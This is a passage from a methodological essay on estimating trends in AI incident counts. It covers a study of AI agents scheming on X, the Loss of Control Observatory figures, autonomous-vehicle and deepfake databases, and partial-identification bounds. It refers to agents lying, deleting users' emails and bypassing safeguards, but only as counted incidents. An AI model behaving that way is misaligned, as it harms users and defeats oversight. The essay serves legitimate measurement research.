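| Posts that a stronger model scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates and experiments | 698 |

The first model had instructions to keep anything borderline, and the second had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and the chosen model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an agreement of 0.77 with their consensus. Using one model for the whole period also avoided the break in a series that a change of software can cause.

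Removing duplicates mattered because a single case of an AI agent deleting a user's emails accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups about the same product and the same type of action within 60 days. This sometimes joined separate events, and the researchers had to split one group into six different cases in which Claude had deleted data. They checked only groups of three or more posts. False merges are more likely when there are more incidents, so any that remain probably make the growth look slightly smaller than it was.

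Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the first and last 32 days of the period, which they call months. They used two measures of attention, the number of flagged posts and the number of posts that mention AI along with a negative reaction:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | ×4.9 |
| Flagged posts | 31,159 | 53,449 | ×1.7 |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | ×1.3 |

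Chance cannot explain the rise in incidents. If the counts were Poisson, the 95% interval for the growth factor would be 3.8 to 6.4. The variance of the daily counts was about 1.8 times the Poisson value, which widens the interval to roughly 3.4 to 7.0.

Dividing the growth in incidents by the growth in flagged posts leaves a factor of 2.9, and dividing by the growth in negative posts leaves 3.9. The paper's figures are 2.94 and 3.51. They appear to come from daily data, and the average of daily ratios generally differs from the ratio of the totals. For example, if there are 10 incidents among 1,000 posts one day and 10 among 3,000 the next, the daily shares average 0.67%, but the share for both days together is 0.5%. The paper's appendix also gives the growth in daily negative posts as 1.39, whereas the monthly totals give 1.27. Dividing the 4.9-fold growth in incidents by 1.39 gives 3.5.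 The paper's third figure, a 4.2-fold rise in incidents as a share of negative posts, seems to come from dividing two rounded percentages, 0.17% and 0.04%.

The researchers also fitted a Poisson regression to the daily counts. Without controls, incidents grew by 1.3% a day, or about 47% a month. After controlling for both measures of attention, growth fell to 0.8% a day, or about 27% a month. At the lower rate, incidents would grow by a factor of about 2.6 over the 120 days between the first and last months, close to the 2.9 from simple division. The methods agree because they use the same data on attention, so their agreement does not show that those data are a valid proxy.

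### How much of the remainder is harm

The two measures of attention have opposite weaknesses. Flagged posts are closely tied to the reporting process, since every incident in the study began as one, but real incidents can easily increase their number. Negative posts cover every kind of complaint about AI, so scheming affects their number less, but they are a less reliable indicator of whether a programmer who catches an AI agent in a lie will post the evidence.

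The remaining factor of 2.9 overstates the growth in events if users became more likely to post good evidence. Flagged posts measure how much people talk about misbehaving AI, but an incident requires a convincing screenshot or chat log. The share of flagged posts that counted as credible reports grew from about 0.2% to 0.6%. This could be because there were more real incidents or because users had learned from popular posts which screenshots to save. If such learning doubled the share of witnesses who post clear evidence, the factor of 2.9 would shrink to 1.4.

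The remainder is too low if incidents prompted some of the discussion. Even a small effect of this kind could explain all the growth in flagged posts. Suppose real events prompted 18% of the flagged posts in the first month, including comments and jokes about them, and that the number of such posts rises in proportion to the number of events. A 4.9-fold rise in events would then raise flagged posts by a factor of 1.7 (0.82 + 0.18 × 4.9) with no change in the reporting rate, and dividing by 1.7 would remove part of a real increase. For negative posts, a share of 7% would be enough to explain all the growth.

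The 895 credible reports alone could not have had this effect, because they make up only 0.5% of the flagged posts. The feedback would have to come from wider commentary. Checking a random sample of flagged posts from the first month could show how many were reactions to a specific event.

More use of AI agents could also have raised the number of incidents. Those extra incidents would be real, so counting them is not an error in the adjustment, but they would not by themselves show that the agents are behaving worse. Several widely used agents and agent frameworks came out during the study, including OpenClaw in November 2025 and new coding models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the following months. *Scheming in the wild* gives no figures for how many people used them or how often.

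With invented values for reporting and use, very different histories fit the same rise from 65 to 319:

| Assumption | Reporting rate | Agent use | Events | Events per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts track reporting | ×1.7 | ×1 | ×2.9 | ×2.9 |
| Incidents caused all the extra posts | ×1 | ×1 | ×4.9 | ×4.9 |
| Users also became twice as ready to post evidence | ×3.4 | ×1 | ×1.4 | ×1.4 |
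| Flagged posts track reporting, and use tripled | ×1.7 | ×3 | ×2.9 | ×0.95 |
| Readiness doubled and use tripled | ×3.4 | ×3 | ×1.4 | ×0.5 |

A real increase in the number of events is plausible, because agents spread quickly during those months and the increase left after adjustment is large. Reporting could explain all of that 2.9-fold increase only if the reporting rate grew by a further factor of 2.9 that neither measure of attention captured. A rise in events per use is much less certain, because a tripling of use would be enough to explain the increase.

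Shaffer Shane and colleagues are cautious in most of the paper about what caused the rise. They list more capable models, wider use, changes in reporting and changes in the models' own tendencies as possible reasons. They accept that their method cannot reliably track those tendencies over time, because that would require knowing the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not. In the appendix, they go further and conclude that general growth in discussion of AI does not explain the increase. Their regression supports this only for discussion as measured by the two post counts.

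They also think the true rate is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, because many users never post, companies keep transcripts confidential, and the study covers only X. The gap between the true and reported rates may well have changed during the study, as agents spread from programmers who post on X to office workers who do not. In that case, the reporting rate could have fallen while flagged posts rose, and the adjusted figure would understate the growth in events.

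### The figure for July 2026

CLTR now runs the count continuously as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up 94% from 158 in June. In the 30 days to 7 August it recorded 338.

The near doubling owes much to a low count in June. Converted to daily rates, the series looks different:

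| Period | Incidents per day |
|---|---|
| 9 February to 12 March | 10.0 |
| Peak in March | 10.5 |
| June | 5.3 |
| July | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August | 11.3 |

July was therefore no higher than late winter, and the new record was only 8% above the one from March. The change from June to July is still too large to be chance. But agent use probably did not halve in the spring and double again in a month, so something else must have contributed to the swing, such as new products, a few popular posts that encouraged others, or changes in how the observatory collects its data. An analyst could test the explanation about popular posts using the number of flagged posts in June and July.

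The observatory warns that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems in public, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026). Software developers posted most of the 2026 cases, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), so their habits strongly influence the total.

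Eastern Eye also reports that a growing proportion of the incidents are in the higher severity classes. This is some evidence that users did not merely become more willing to post trivial cases, which would have lowered that proportion. The evidence is weaker if the observatory still uses the study's scoring scale, because incidents score higher on that scale for clear proof as well as for serious behaviour. Longer transcripts from users would then raise the scores even if the agents behaved no worse.

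News coverage of the July figure then added to a different count, the one kept by OECD's AIM. The AIM entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* is about the observatory's announcement, and AIM's software classified it as a separate incident. The entry describes only events that users had already posted on X, more than 300 of them.

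## Tests on autonomous vehicles and deepfakes

Nobody can check how well the attention adjustment worked for posts on X, because no complete record of misbehaving AI agents exists. Autonomous vehicles allow a better test. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), whether or not journalists hear of them. Analysts can therefore compare incidents reported in the news with a mandatory record of similar events.

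Abraham and colleagues made this comparison in their public health study. They then applied similar methods to deepfakes, which have no mandatory record.

### From monthly counts to phases

Health agencies often describe an epidemic by its phase, because case counts are too unreliable for exact estimates. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for AI incidents and assign one to each month by simple rules:

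| Phase | Meaning | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident | Count of zero |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents appear now and then | Low and rising |
| Rapid expansion | Incidents grow faster than use | Rising from any level |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Incidents stay at a high level | High and not rising |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue at a lower level | Medium and not rising |
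| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are few and mild | Low and not rising |

A month's level is its distance from the series average in standard deviations. For vehicles, a month is low if it is more than 0.3 standard deviations below the average and high if it is at least 0.3 above. A month counts as rising if the slope over three months exceeds 0.05.

The method makes up to three corrections before assigning phases. It raises recent counts to allow for late reports, divides the counts by a measure of exposure where one exists, and adjusts for media attention. The vehicle analysis omits the media adjustment because the team judged that bursts of coverage after fatal crashes are too short to bias the series.

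The delay correction also covers only the time from an event to the publication of an article, while correcting database counts requires the time until an editor enters the case. If a newspaper covers a crash the next day and the AIID adds it a year later, the method treats the delay as one day.

The team also looked for lasting shifts in each series with two standard methods. A *hidden Markov model* is a state-space model in which the hidden state can take only a few values. Each month the system is in one of, say, six states. It moves from state i to state j with probability A_ij, and the count in state k follows a distribution with its own average:

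y_t given state k ~ Normal(m_k, s_k²)

The software estimates the averages, the spreads and the transition probabilities, then calculates how likely each state was in each month. This worked badly for vehicles. The monthly counts take only five different values and 57% of them are zero, so the model could assign one state to the zeros alone and shrink that state's spread s_k towards zero. The likelihood then grows without limit, although the model has learned nothing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and suggest a Poisson version. They kept six states to match the six phases.

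*Changepoint detection* looks for dates at which the average shifts. The algorithm they used, PELT, chooses the breaks that minimise

Σ (y_t − average of its segment)² + ρ × number of breaks

where ρ is a penalty for each break. Suppose ten months average 1 incident and the next ten average 3. Using a single average of 2 adds 1 to the squared error of every month, or 20 in total, so the algorithm inserts a break if ρ is below 20.

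Abraham and colleagues do not estimate a reporting rate anywhere in the study or its appendices. A state in their hidden Markov model is a typical level of recorded incidents, regardless of what produced it. If reporting doubled while harm stayed constant, the model would enter a higher state, and PELT would find a break. The comparison with DMV data therefore tests whether lightly adjusted news counts follow collisions. It does not test a model that represents changes in harm and reporting separately, so their conclusion that all similar model-centred methods are inadequate goes beyond the evidence.

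### News reports against mandatory records

The vehicle data consist of 75 AIID incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with 565 reports. Abraham and colleagues compared them with DMV collisions from January 2019 onwards:

| | AIID | DMV |
|---|---|---|
| Events per month | 0 to 4 | 0 to 22 |
| Breaks in the series | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |

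The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.123. Moving the AIID series by two months to allow for slow coverage raised this to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant. The two series had the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

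The paper describes the overlap as 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is 74. The calculation must have used 85, since 13 matches out of 85 make 15.3% and no whole number of matches out of 74 gives that percentage. An appendix numbers October 2023 as month 57, which fits a series that starts with January 2019 as month 0. If the series does start there, 85 months would end in January 2026, eleven months after the AIID vehicle data stop. Filling those months with zeros would have created eleven automatic disagreements. Without them, agreement would be 13 out of 74, or 17.6%, which is still poor.

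The data also limited how high kappa could be. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so those months were in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. No DMV month was in that phase, so agreement could not exceed 46%. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance. This is weak evidence of a connection, but stronger than the overall figure suggests.

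The matching breaks in February 2021 and November 2024 could be a coincidence. Counting from January 2019 as month 0, all the breaks in the table fall on multiples of five (months 15, 25, 35, 45, 55 and 70). The software probably considered only every fifth month, which is the default in a popular PELT program. With so few possible dates, three AIID breaks and five DMV breaks would share at least two dates by chance about a quarter of the time.

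### Why the two records disagree

Sparse counts would keep the correlation low even if the AIID recorded a constant share of collisions. Let the monthly number of collisions have mean M and variance V, and let each collision enter the database with probability p. The expected correlation between collisions and recorded incidents is then

√( pV / (pV + (1 − p)M) )

The DMV data include 793 collision reports over 85 months, or about 9 a month, and the AIID had about 0.8 vehicle incidents a month in the early 2020s, which suggests a reporting rate p of roughly 9%. If we assume that monthly collisions have a standard deviation of 5, the formula gives a correlation of only 0.46 even if the reporting rate were perfectly steady. The observed correlation is lower, at 0.123, and its 95% interval reaches only about 0.34, so chance variation in small counts probably doesn't fully explain it.

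Sparse counts also make the phases erratic. One incident after two months with none gives a slope of 0.5, ten times the threshold for rapid expansion. A month with a single incident is 0.44 standard deviations above the average, so when the count isn't rising, its phase depends on the threshold the analyst chooses. In the study's own check, raising the upper threshold to 0.5 moved 26 of the 128 months from "unmitigated" to "mitigated". The published shares of months in each phase match a threshold of 0.5, although the paper gives 0.3.

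Another reason for the mismatch is that journalists mostly cover serious collisions, while companies must report minor ones to the DMV too. *Reporting Collisions*, in the California Code of Regulations, requires a company to report within ten days any collision that damages property or injures someone, so a scraped bumper counts as much as a serious injury. The AIID's total can therefore follow severe crashes while the DMV's follows minor ones. Comparing only crashes with injuries would remove much of this difference but leave even fewer events.

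The AIID set also includes incidents that do not belong in a record of collisions during autonomous testing in California, such as Tesla crashes with a human supervising, incidents outside California, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software, and a case in which the Waze navigation app directed drivers towards wildfires. This mismatch lowers the correlation, but it is not evidence of how completely the AIID records collisions during such testing.

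The mandatory record also has gaps, because the rule quoted above applies only to vehicles operating under a testing permit. If a company moves its cars to a permit for commercial service, the rule no longer covers their collisions, and the recorded number can fall even if the cars crash as often as before. An analyst who uses the DMV series as ground truth has to check which permit each vehicle had.

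Some of the disagreement seems to come from selective coverage. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the company suspended its operations. Cruise's collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AIID series rose by 0.37 standard deviations over the same period. Abraham and colleagues attribute this rise to intense coverage, though the rise is far from statistically significant. A reporting rate that changes over time is meant to capture this kind of event, but the study's method doesn't include one.

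### Incidents per mile

The DMV also collects mileage. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the AIID recorded 39 vehicle incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. If the true rate had been constant, a slope at least this steep would occur by chance about 27% of the time (p = 0.274).

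Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing use, rather than growing danger, accounts for the number of incidents. The data are consistent with this but do not establish that the incident rate declined. The 95% interval for the slope runs from about −0.065 to +0.019, which over four years means anything from a fall of 3.1 incidents per million miles to a rise of 0.9. The average rate was 1.67. The calculation also divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

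Even a clear fall would only show that *recorded* incidents per mile, λ_t × p_t, had fallen. Journalists might cover the first minor robotaxi collision in a city and ignore the fiftieth, which would lower the recorded rate even if the cars were no safer.

The trend also depends on which date the analyst uses. One of the study's regressions finds that AIID vehicle incidents rose by a statistically significant 44% for every 37 months. When the team counted by report date instead of incident date, the trend was downward.

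### The case for expert judgement

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know an industry can read the AIID better than an algorithm. To show this, they excluded the supervised Teslas, concentrated on California and read the reports. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022 that marked the company's expansion, and Cruise's withdrawal after October 2023. In the version of their paper for the machine learning conference ICML, they write that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

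Reading the reports removed irrelevant incidents that the statistical comparison had kept, and it explained why the number of cars changed. But the evidence that it finds the right dates is weak. The first turning point came before the DMV comparison began. The second came six months after the nearest DMV break, which was in December 2021, and the third came two months after the August 2023 break. With five DMV breaks in 74 months, 56 of those months lie within six months of a break, so two dates picked at random would both be that close 57% of the time.

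The readers also missed the DMV breaks of April 2020, February 2021 and November 2024, two of which the algorithm had found in the AIID data. Their judgments were not independent of the DMV record, because the same team had analysed it and knew the history of Cruise. A proper test would ask several experts who had not seen the collision data to write down dates and probabilities in advance.

A deeper problem is that the experts assumed companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so changes in incidents mostly follow miles driven. That may be reasonable for vehicles, but it presumes how the harm rate behaves before anyone looks at the data. Abraham and colleagues accept that their reading identifies changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. Mengesha and colleagues' framework distinguishes the two by estimating the trends in harm and exposure separately before assigning a category.

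### A break in the deepfake series

Abraham and colleagues also analysed 296 AIID deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. To measure exposure, they added up the stars given to eight face-swapping or voice-cloning tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects they like. They halved each star's weight every 24 months. To measure attention, they used Google searches for "deepfake".

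They put these into a negative binomial regression:

log μ_t = α + β₁t + β₂t² + β₃ × (search interest) + log(exposure)

Here μ_t is the expected number of recorded incidents. An increase of one standard deviation in search interest is associated with 88% more incidents, but the 95% interval runs from 15% fewer to 4.2 times as many. The method then treats the 88% as exact, although people also search more when there are more deepfakes.

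What the study calls excess risk is the gap between the recorded count and the fitted one:

log y_t − log μ̂_t

This is a poor measure of the trend in harm, because the fitted value already includes a trend. If deepfake harms per unit of exposure doubled every year, the β₁t term would absorb the growth, and excess risk would stay flat. The formula is also undefined for months without incidents, because zero has no logarithm. The average before mid-2020 was 0.2 incidents a month, so most of those months must have had none, and their excess risk depends on the number used to replace zero. Using 0.5 instead of 0.1 would raise the logarithm by 1.6.

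PELT found the main break in March 2022. For the next 43 months, excess risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the series mean, which Abraham and colleagues interpret as a permanent move to an "endemic" phase. They link the break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both tools came out in 2023, and Roop went viral that year according to the study's own list of tools. The raw count also surged in 2023, so the tools match that surge better than they match the earlier break.

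The date of the break is uncertain. Like the vehicle breaks, it could fall only at five-month steps from the start of the series, so the nearest alternatives were October 2021 and August 2022. In a check on the GitHub measure, the main break fell in February 2022 with half-lives of 6 and 12 months, but in September 2021 with the 24-month half-life, the study's main choice.

A lower penalty gives five segments instead of three, and they suggest a different history:

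| Period | Incidents per month | Excess risk (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 – June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 – September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| October 2021 – December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| January 2023 – January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| February – September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

In this version, risk in 2022 was the same as in 2017–2020, and it jumped in January 2023. By 2025 recorded incidents had doubled, but the GitHub measure had also grown, so risk was almost back to its old level. The six-phase rules label this last period, which had 13 incidents a month, "rare and mitigated". This version contradicts both the date of the break and the claim that risk never came back down, though Abraham and colleagues regard the overall finding as unchanged.

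The study also tests whether new policies reduced deepfake risk. Its main positive result is for a TikTok policy of August 2020, after which excess risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations (p = 0.002). The test compares the three months before the policy with the three months after. At the rates in the table, those six months would contain one or two incidents in total, which is too few to support the paper's conclusion that rules on individual platforms work while international agreements do not.

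### Why stable results can still be wrong

Abraham and colleagues varied the half-life, the penalty, the phase thresholds and the assumed clustering of incidents. They found a move from low to high risk in most of these checks and describe the result as robust. The checks are useful for showing whether the result depends on such choices, for example a half-life of 24 months rather than 12. But every version uses the same AIID counts, so if a change in reporting caused a break in those counts, every version will tend to find it.

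Reporting could plausibly have changed around that time. Contributors had to collect the oldest cases retrospectively, whereas for incidents after 2021 the study finds a median of one day between an event and its first coverage. If harm per use never changed but the reporting rate tripled in early 2022 as more contributors began to follow the news, varying the half-life or the penalty would not reveal that reporting caused the break. The half-life affects only the exposure measure, and the penalty only determines how large a break must be to be detected.

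Testing what caused the break would require data that the change in reporting did not affect. For example, researchers could search a fixed set of newspapers from 2019 to 2025, using the same search terms and definition throughout, and see whether the break remains. This would remove the effect of changes in how the AIID collects incidents, but not of changes in newspaper coverage. Removing that effect too would take a repeated survey of victims.

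### Federal crash reports and a changed threshold

Since June 2021, an order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report crashes in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order distinguishes automated driving systems, which do all the driving, from Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises. According to NHTSA, companies originally had to report a crash involving an automated driving system if it caused any property damage or injury.

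NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the reporting rules on June 16, 2025. Companies must still report an automated-driving crash within five days if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, a tow-away, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. They report milder crashes monthly, and only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, their vehicle was the only one involved, or their vehicle struck something. If another car bumps a stationary robotaxi and causes $500 of damage, the robotaxi company no longer has to report it.

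Reports could therefore drop after that date without any change in safety. Suppose there were 100 crashes a month before the change, 40 of which the new rule would exempt. If crashes then rise to 110 and the same share is exempt, companies report 66. The recorded count falls by 34% even though crashes rise by 10%.

If the older reports describe the damage well enough, the analyst can apply the new rule to them and compare 60 with 66. This may be difficult because the narratives often mention only "minor damage". It is safer to follow crashes that both the old and new rules cover, such as those with an air bag deployment. An analyst using a state-space model can instead add a jump to the reporting rate in June 2025, but cannot determine its size from the counts alone. If the jump has a vague prior, the model loses most of its information about how harm changed across that date.

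Other changes affect the count. The 2025 order normally requires only one company to report a crash that several might have reported before. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, has separate files for before and after the change. It warns that companies sometimes confused automated driving with Level 2 in earlier reports. An analyst who joins the files without removing duplicates and correcting these labels could create a false trend in either category.

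For Level 2 systems, the reporting rate also depends on the technology in the car. Some manufacturers receive crash data almost immediately, while others learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them, and they cannot report crashes they never hear about, even when the law requires reporting. As more cars send data automatically, reported crashes can rise even if drivers crash no more often.

The federal crash data lack the mileage needed as a denominator for crash rates. In May 2026, NHTSA proposed to keep the 2025 rules for three more years and rejected requests to add mileage, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The agency said the order is an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare technologies. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable automated-driving crashes a year and plans to turn the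 order into a permanent regulation, which could change the rules again. A separate programme, AV STEP, would have required some companies to report and publish more data, but NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied federal records on vehicles that drive themselves within a limited area and found that many were unsuitable for safety comparisons (IIHS, 2026). They excluded 25% of the unique records because the incident was off public roads, a human was driving, or there was no crash. They judged 78% of the remaining crashes to be milder than those human drivers usually report to the police, which left about 165 of every 1,000 unique records. In a comment to NHTSA describing the study, IIHS asked the agency to collect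 monthly mileage for each location.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces rules that require mileage data and expand collision reporting. The mileage data should improve estimates of exposure, but the wider reporting will break the collision series, because it adds collisions that were not reportable before. A rise in reported collisions after the rules take effect will therefore need the same treatment as the federal drop of 2025.

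### A fairer test

Vehicle data could still test a model that treats the reporting rate as hidden. The analyst would give the model the news-based incidents and the miles driven, withhold the mandatory record, and check how well the model estimates it.

The analyst first defines one event for both sources, such as a collision on a California road that injures someone while the car is driving itself. The analyst then removes AIID records that don't meet the definition and dates the rest by when the collision happened. The mileage must cover commercial service as well as testing, or exposure will seem to fall when companies change permits. The test period should also end before any change in the reporting rules, unless the analyst can apply one threshold throughout.

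The model needs separate random walks for the harm rate and the reporting rate, and a proxy for attention, such as the number of local journalists who cover transport. The analyst should publish the priors and the estimates before anyone compares them with the hidden record, because otherwise it is too easy to adjust a prior until the estimates match the record.

Since incident counts and mileage cannot separate harm from reporting, a version without anchors should do badly or give very wide intervals. The more useful question is how much a few years of mandatory data improve it:

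| Mandatory data the model receives | What the test can show |
|---|---|
| None | Whether the intervals are wide enough to contain the true counts |
| First year only | How quickly the estimates get worse after an audit |
| First and last years | How well two audits determine the years between them |

The intervals should contain the hidden yearly counts about 95% of the time. They should also be reasonably narrow, since an interval from one collision to a million would always contain the count. One way to reward both is to score each version by the probability it gave to the actual count.

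The model should also outperform simple baselines. One could assume that collisions rise in proportion to miles driven, and another that the AIID always records the same share of incidents. If the mileage baseline does as well as the full model, the news-based incidents have not improved the estimates. Blinded experts could also give their own intervals for each year, for comparison with the model's.

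With so few AIID incidents, such a test could detect only large errors. Suppose the 39 incidents from the four years with mileage data all meet the definition, with 15 in the first half and 24 in the second. Even with constant reporting, the 95% interval for the growth in collisions would run from a factor of 0.8 to 3.1. If the log of the reporting rate drifts with a standard deviation of 0.3 a year, the interval widens to roughly 0.6 to 4.2. Including more cities would help. So would a new search of local news for collisions the AIID missed, provided the searchers use the same method for every year and do not look at the mandatory record.

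## Bounds, sensitivity analysis and abstention

Most AI harms have no mandatory record like the one for vehicle collisions, so an analyst often has to describe a trend without a good anchor. One option is to report every trend that is consistent with a stated assumption about reporting. Leaving chance aside, the basic relation is the same as with two audits:

N₂ / N₁ = (y₂ / y₁) × (p₁ / p₂)

For the AIID's published counts, y₂ / y₁ is 362 / 233, or 1.55. Suppose we know only that the database recorded between 5% and 20% of events in each year. The true ratio is lowest if reporting rose from 5% to 20% (1.55 × 0.25 = 0.39) and highest if it fell from 20% to 5% (1.55 × 4 = 6.2). The number of events may therefore have fallen by as much as 61% or grown as much as sixfold.

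Econometricians call this *partial identification*. The data and assumptions restrict the quantity to a range, the *identified set*, rather than a single value. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends starting with the weakest assumptions and then showing how much each stronger one narrows the range. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

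Some missing data are fairly harmless under this approach. If 10% of people in a random sample don't answer a yes-or-no question, the share of yes answers is still known to within 10 percentage points, because at worst the missing answers are all yes or all no. Incident counts have no such limit, because nobody knows how many events are missing. Without any assumption about reporting, the true number of incidents could have changed by any positive ratio.

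### Narrowing the range

Limiting how much the reporting rate can change in a year narrows the range considerably:

| Assumption about reporting, 2024 to 2025 | True ratio |
|---|---|
| Between 5% and 20% in each year | 0.39 to 6.2 |
| Changed by at most a factor of 2 | 0.78 to 3.1 |
| Changed by at most a factor of 1.5 | 1.04 to 2.3 |
| Changed by at most a factor of 1.25 | 1.24 to 1.9 |
| Did not fall, and rose by at most half | 1.04 to 1.55 |

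The yearly limits compound over a longer series. A limit of a factor of 1.25 a year allows a total change of a factor of 3 after five years and 4.8 after seven, which is looser than the factor of 4 allowed by the 5–20% range.

*Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) suggests taking such limits from earlier studies, administrative records or theory. They can't come from the counts alone. *Evaluating undercounts in epidemics* criticises a method that claimed to use only reported COVID-19 cases to put an upper bound on the share of cases that were reported. When cases grow by a constant factor g per period, that bound is 1 / (1 + g), whatever the true share. For the AIID's growth factor of 1.55, the formula would give a maximum reporting rate of 39% even if the database recorded 90% of events.

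Sometimes an analyst knows only whether reporting rose or fell. If reporting did not fall, harm rose by at most 55%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses this kind of argument for its index of AI incidents, which fell relative to use. Some of the index's sources overcount incidents, so the proposal treats the observed fall as a cautious estimate of the real one. But a constant overcount cancels out of a trend, so the argument works only if the overcount grew. According to the proposal, growing underreporting probably dominates in the AIID, which would make the fall look too large.

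A second database can narrow the range if it covers the same events. Suppose its recorded count grew by a factor of 1.1 and its reporting rate changed by at most a factor of 1.25. The true ratio is then between 0.88 and 1.38. Combined with the AIID range of 1.04 to 2.3, this leaves 1.04 to 1.38. If the two ranges did not overlap, at least one of the assumptions would have to be wrong, which we couldn't learn from a single database.

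### Tipping points

The analyst can calculate how much the reporting rate would have to grow to explain the whole rise in the count, without assuming a limit on that growth. Here the factor is 1.55, so true harms rose only if the reporting rate grew by a smaller factor. The value at which the conclusion reverses is called the *tipping point*. Allowing for chance variation in the two counts, its 95% interval is 1.32 to 1.83.

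Harm per use rose only if growth in reporting multiplied by growth in use was below 1.55:

| Growth in use | Harm per use rose only if reporting changed by a factor below |
|---|---|
| None | 1.55 |
| ×1.25 | 1.24 |
| ×1.55 | 1.00 |
| ×2 | 0.78 |
| ×3 | 0.52 |

If use doubled, for example, reporting would have to fall by more than 22% for harm per use to have risen.

Stating how much reporting would have to grow to account for the whole rise in recorded incidents may inform a reader more than a single corrected curve. A curve that shows a 25% rise in harm looks like a measurement, but it may result from the analyst's choice to give harm and reporting equally wide priors. If the analyst instead writes that harm rose unless reporting grew by more than 55%, an AIID editor who knows how the database's searches changed can judge whether that much growth is likely. People who disagree about how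 much reporting grew can also agree on this threshold. If nobody can say whether reporting grew by 30% or by 80%, the direction of the trend remains uncertain, but the threshold shows how accurate an audit would need to be.

In medical research, *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology* similarly calculates how unequally drug use must be recorded in two groups to create a false link between a drug and an illness. If a trait doubles the risk of illness, and a database captures 90% of drug use among people with the trait but 50% among everyone else, a harmless drug appears to raise the risk by 10%. Incident counts are more sensitive to changes in recording, since a rise in the reporting rate from 50% to 90% would increase the recorded count by 80% with no change in harm.

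Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose using Manski's bounds and another measure, the E-value, to check findings from incident databases, but they do not apply either to real data. For an observed ratio RR, the E-value is

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio of 1.55, the E-value is 2.48. Suppose an event is 2.48 times as likely to enter the database if a specialist reporter covers it, and the share of events with such coverage rises from about 40% to 100%, also a factor of 2.48. The average reporting rate then grows by a factor of 1.55, just enough to explain the rise. The E-value helps judge one suspected cause at a time, but the overall reporting rate still only has to grow by a factor of 1.55 to explain the rise.

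### How a Bayesian interval differs from bounds

A Bayesian analyst also has to assign probabilities to the values inside the bounds. Suppose one analyst treats the reporting rates for the two years as independent, with every value between 5% and 20% equally likely on a log scale. The 95% interval for the true ratio is then 0.53 to 4.6, and the probability that harm rose is 77%. A second analyst accepts the same limits but thinks reporting was probably near the bottom of the range in 2024 and near the top in 2025. If the probability density falls linearly to zero across the log range for 2024 and rises linearly from zero across it for 2025, the probability that harm rose drops to 46%.

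The two analysts use the same counts and the same bounds, so more records would not resolve their disagreement. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) proves more generally that, with enough data, the posterior settles on the identified set and the prior alone determines how probability is spread within it. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that the most probable region of the posterior leaves out part of the estimated identified set even in large samples. For example, the first analyst's interval excludes a ratio of 5, although that ratio is consistent with both the data and the 5–20% limit.

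A Bayesian interval is better if the analyst has real evidence about where in the range reporting lies, which bounds would discard. Bounds are safer if the prior's shape was chosen only for convenience. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes a compromise, which is to put a prior only on what the data identify and then convert the result into bounds. For the AIID, the data identify the growth in expected records, which has a 95% interval of about 1.32 to 1.83. If reporting changed by at most a factor of 1.5, the true ratio is between 0.88 and 2.7.

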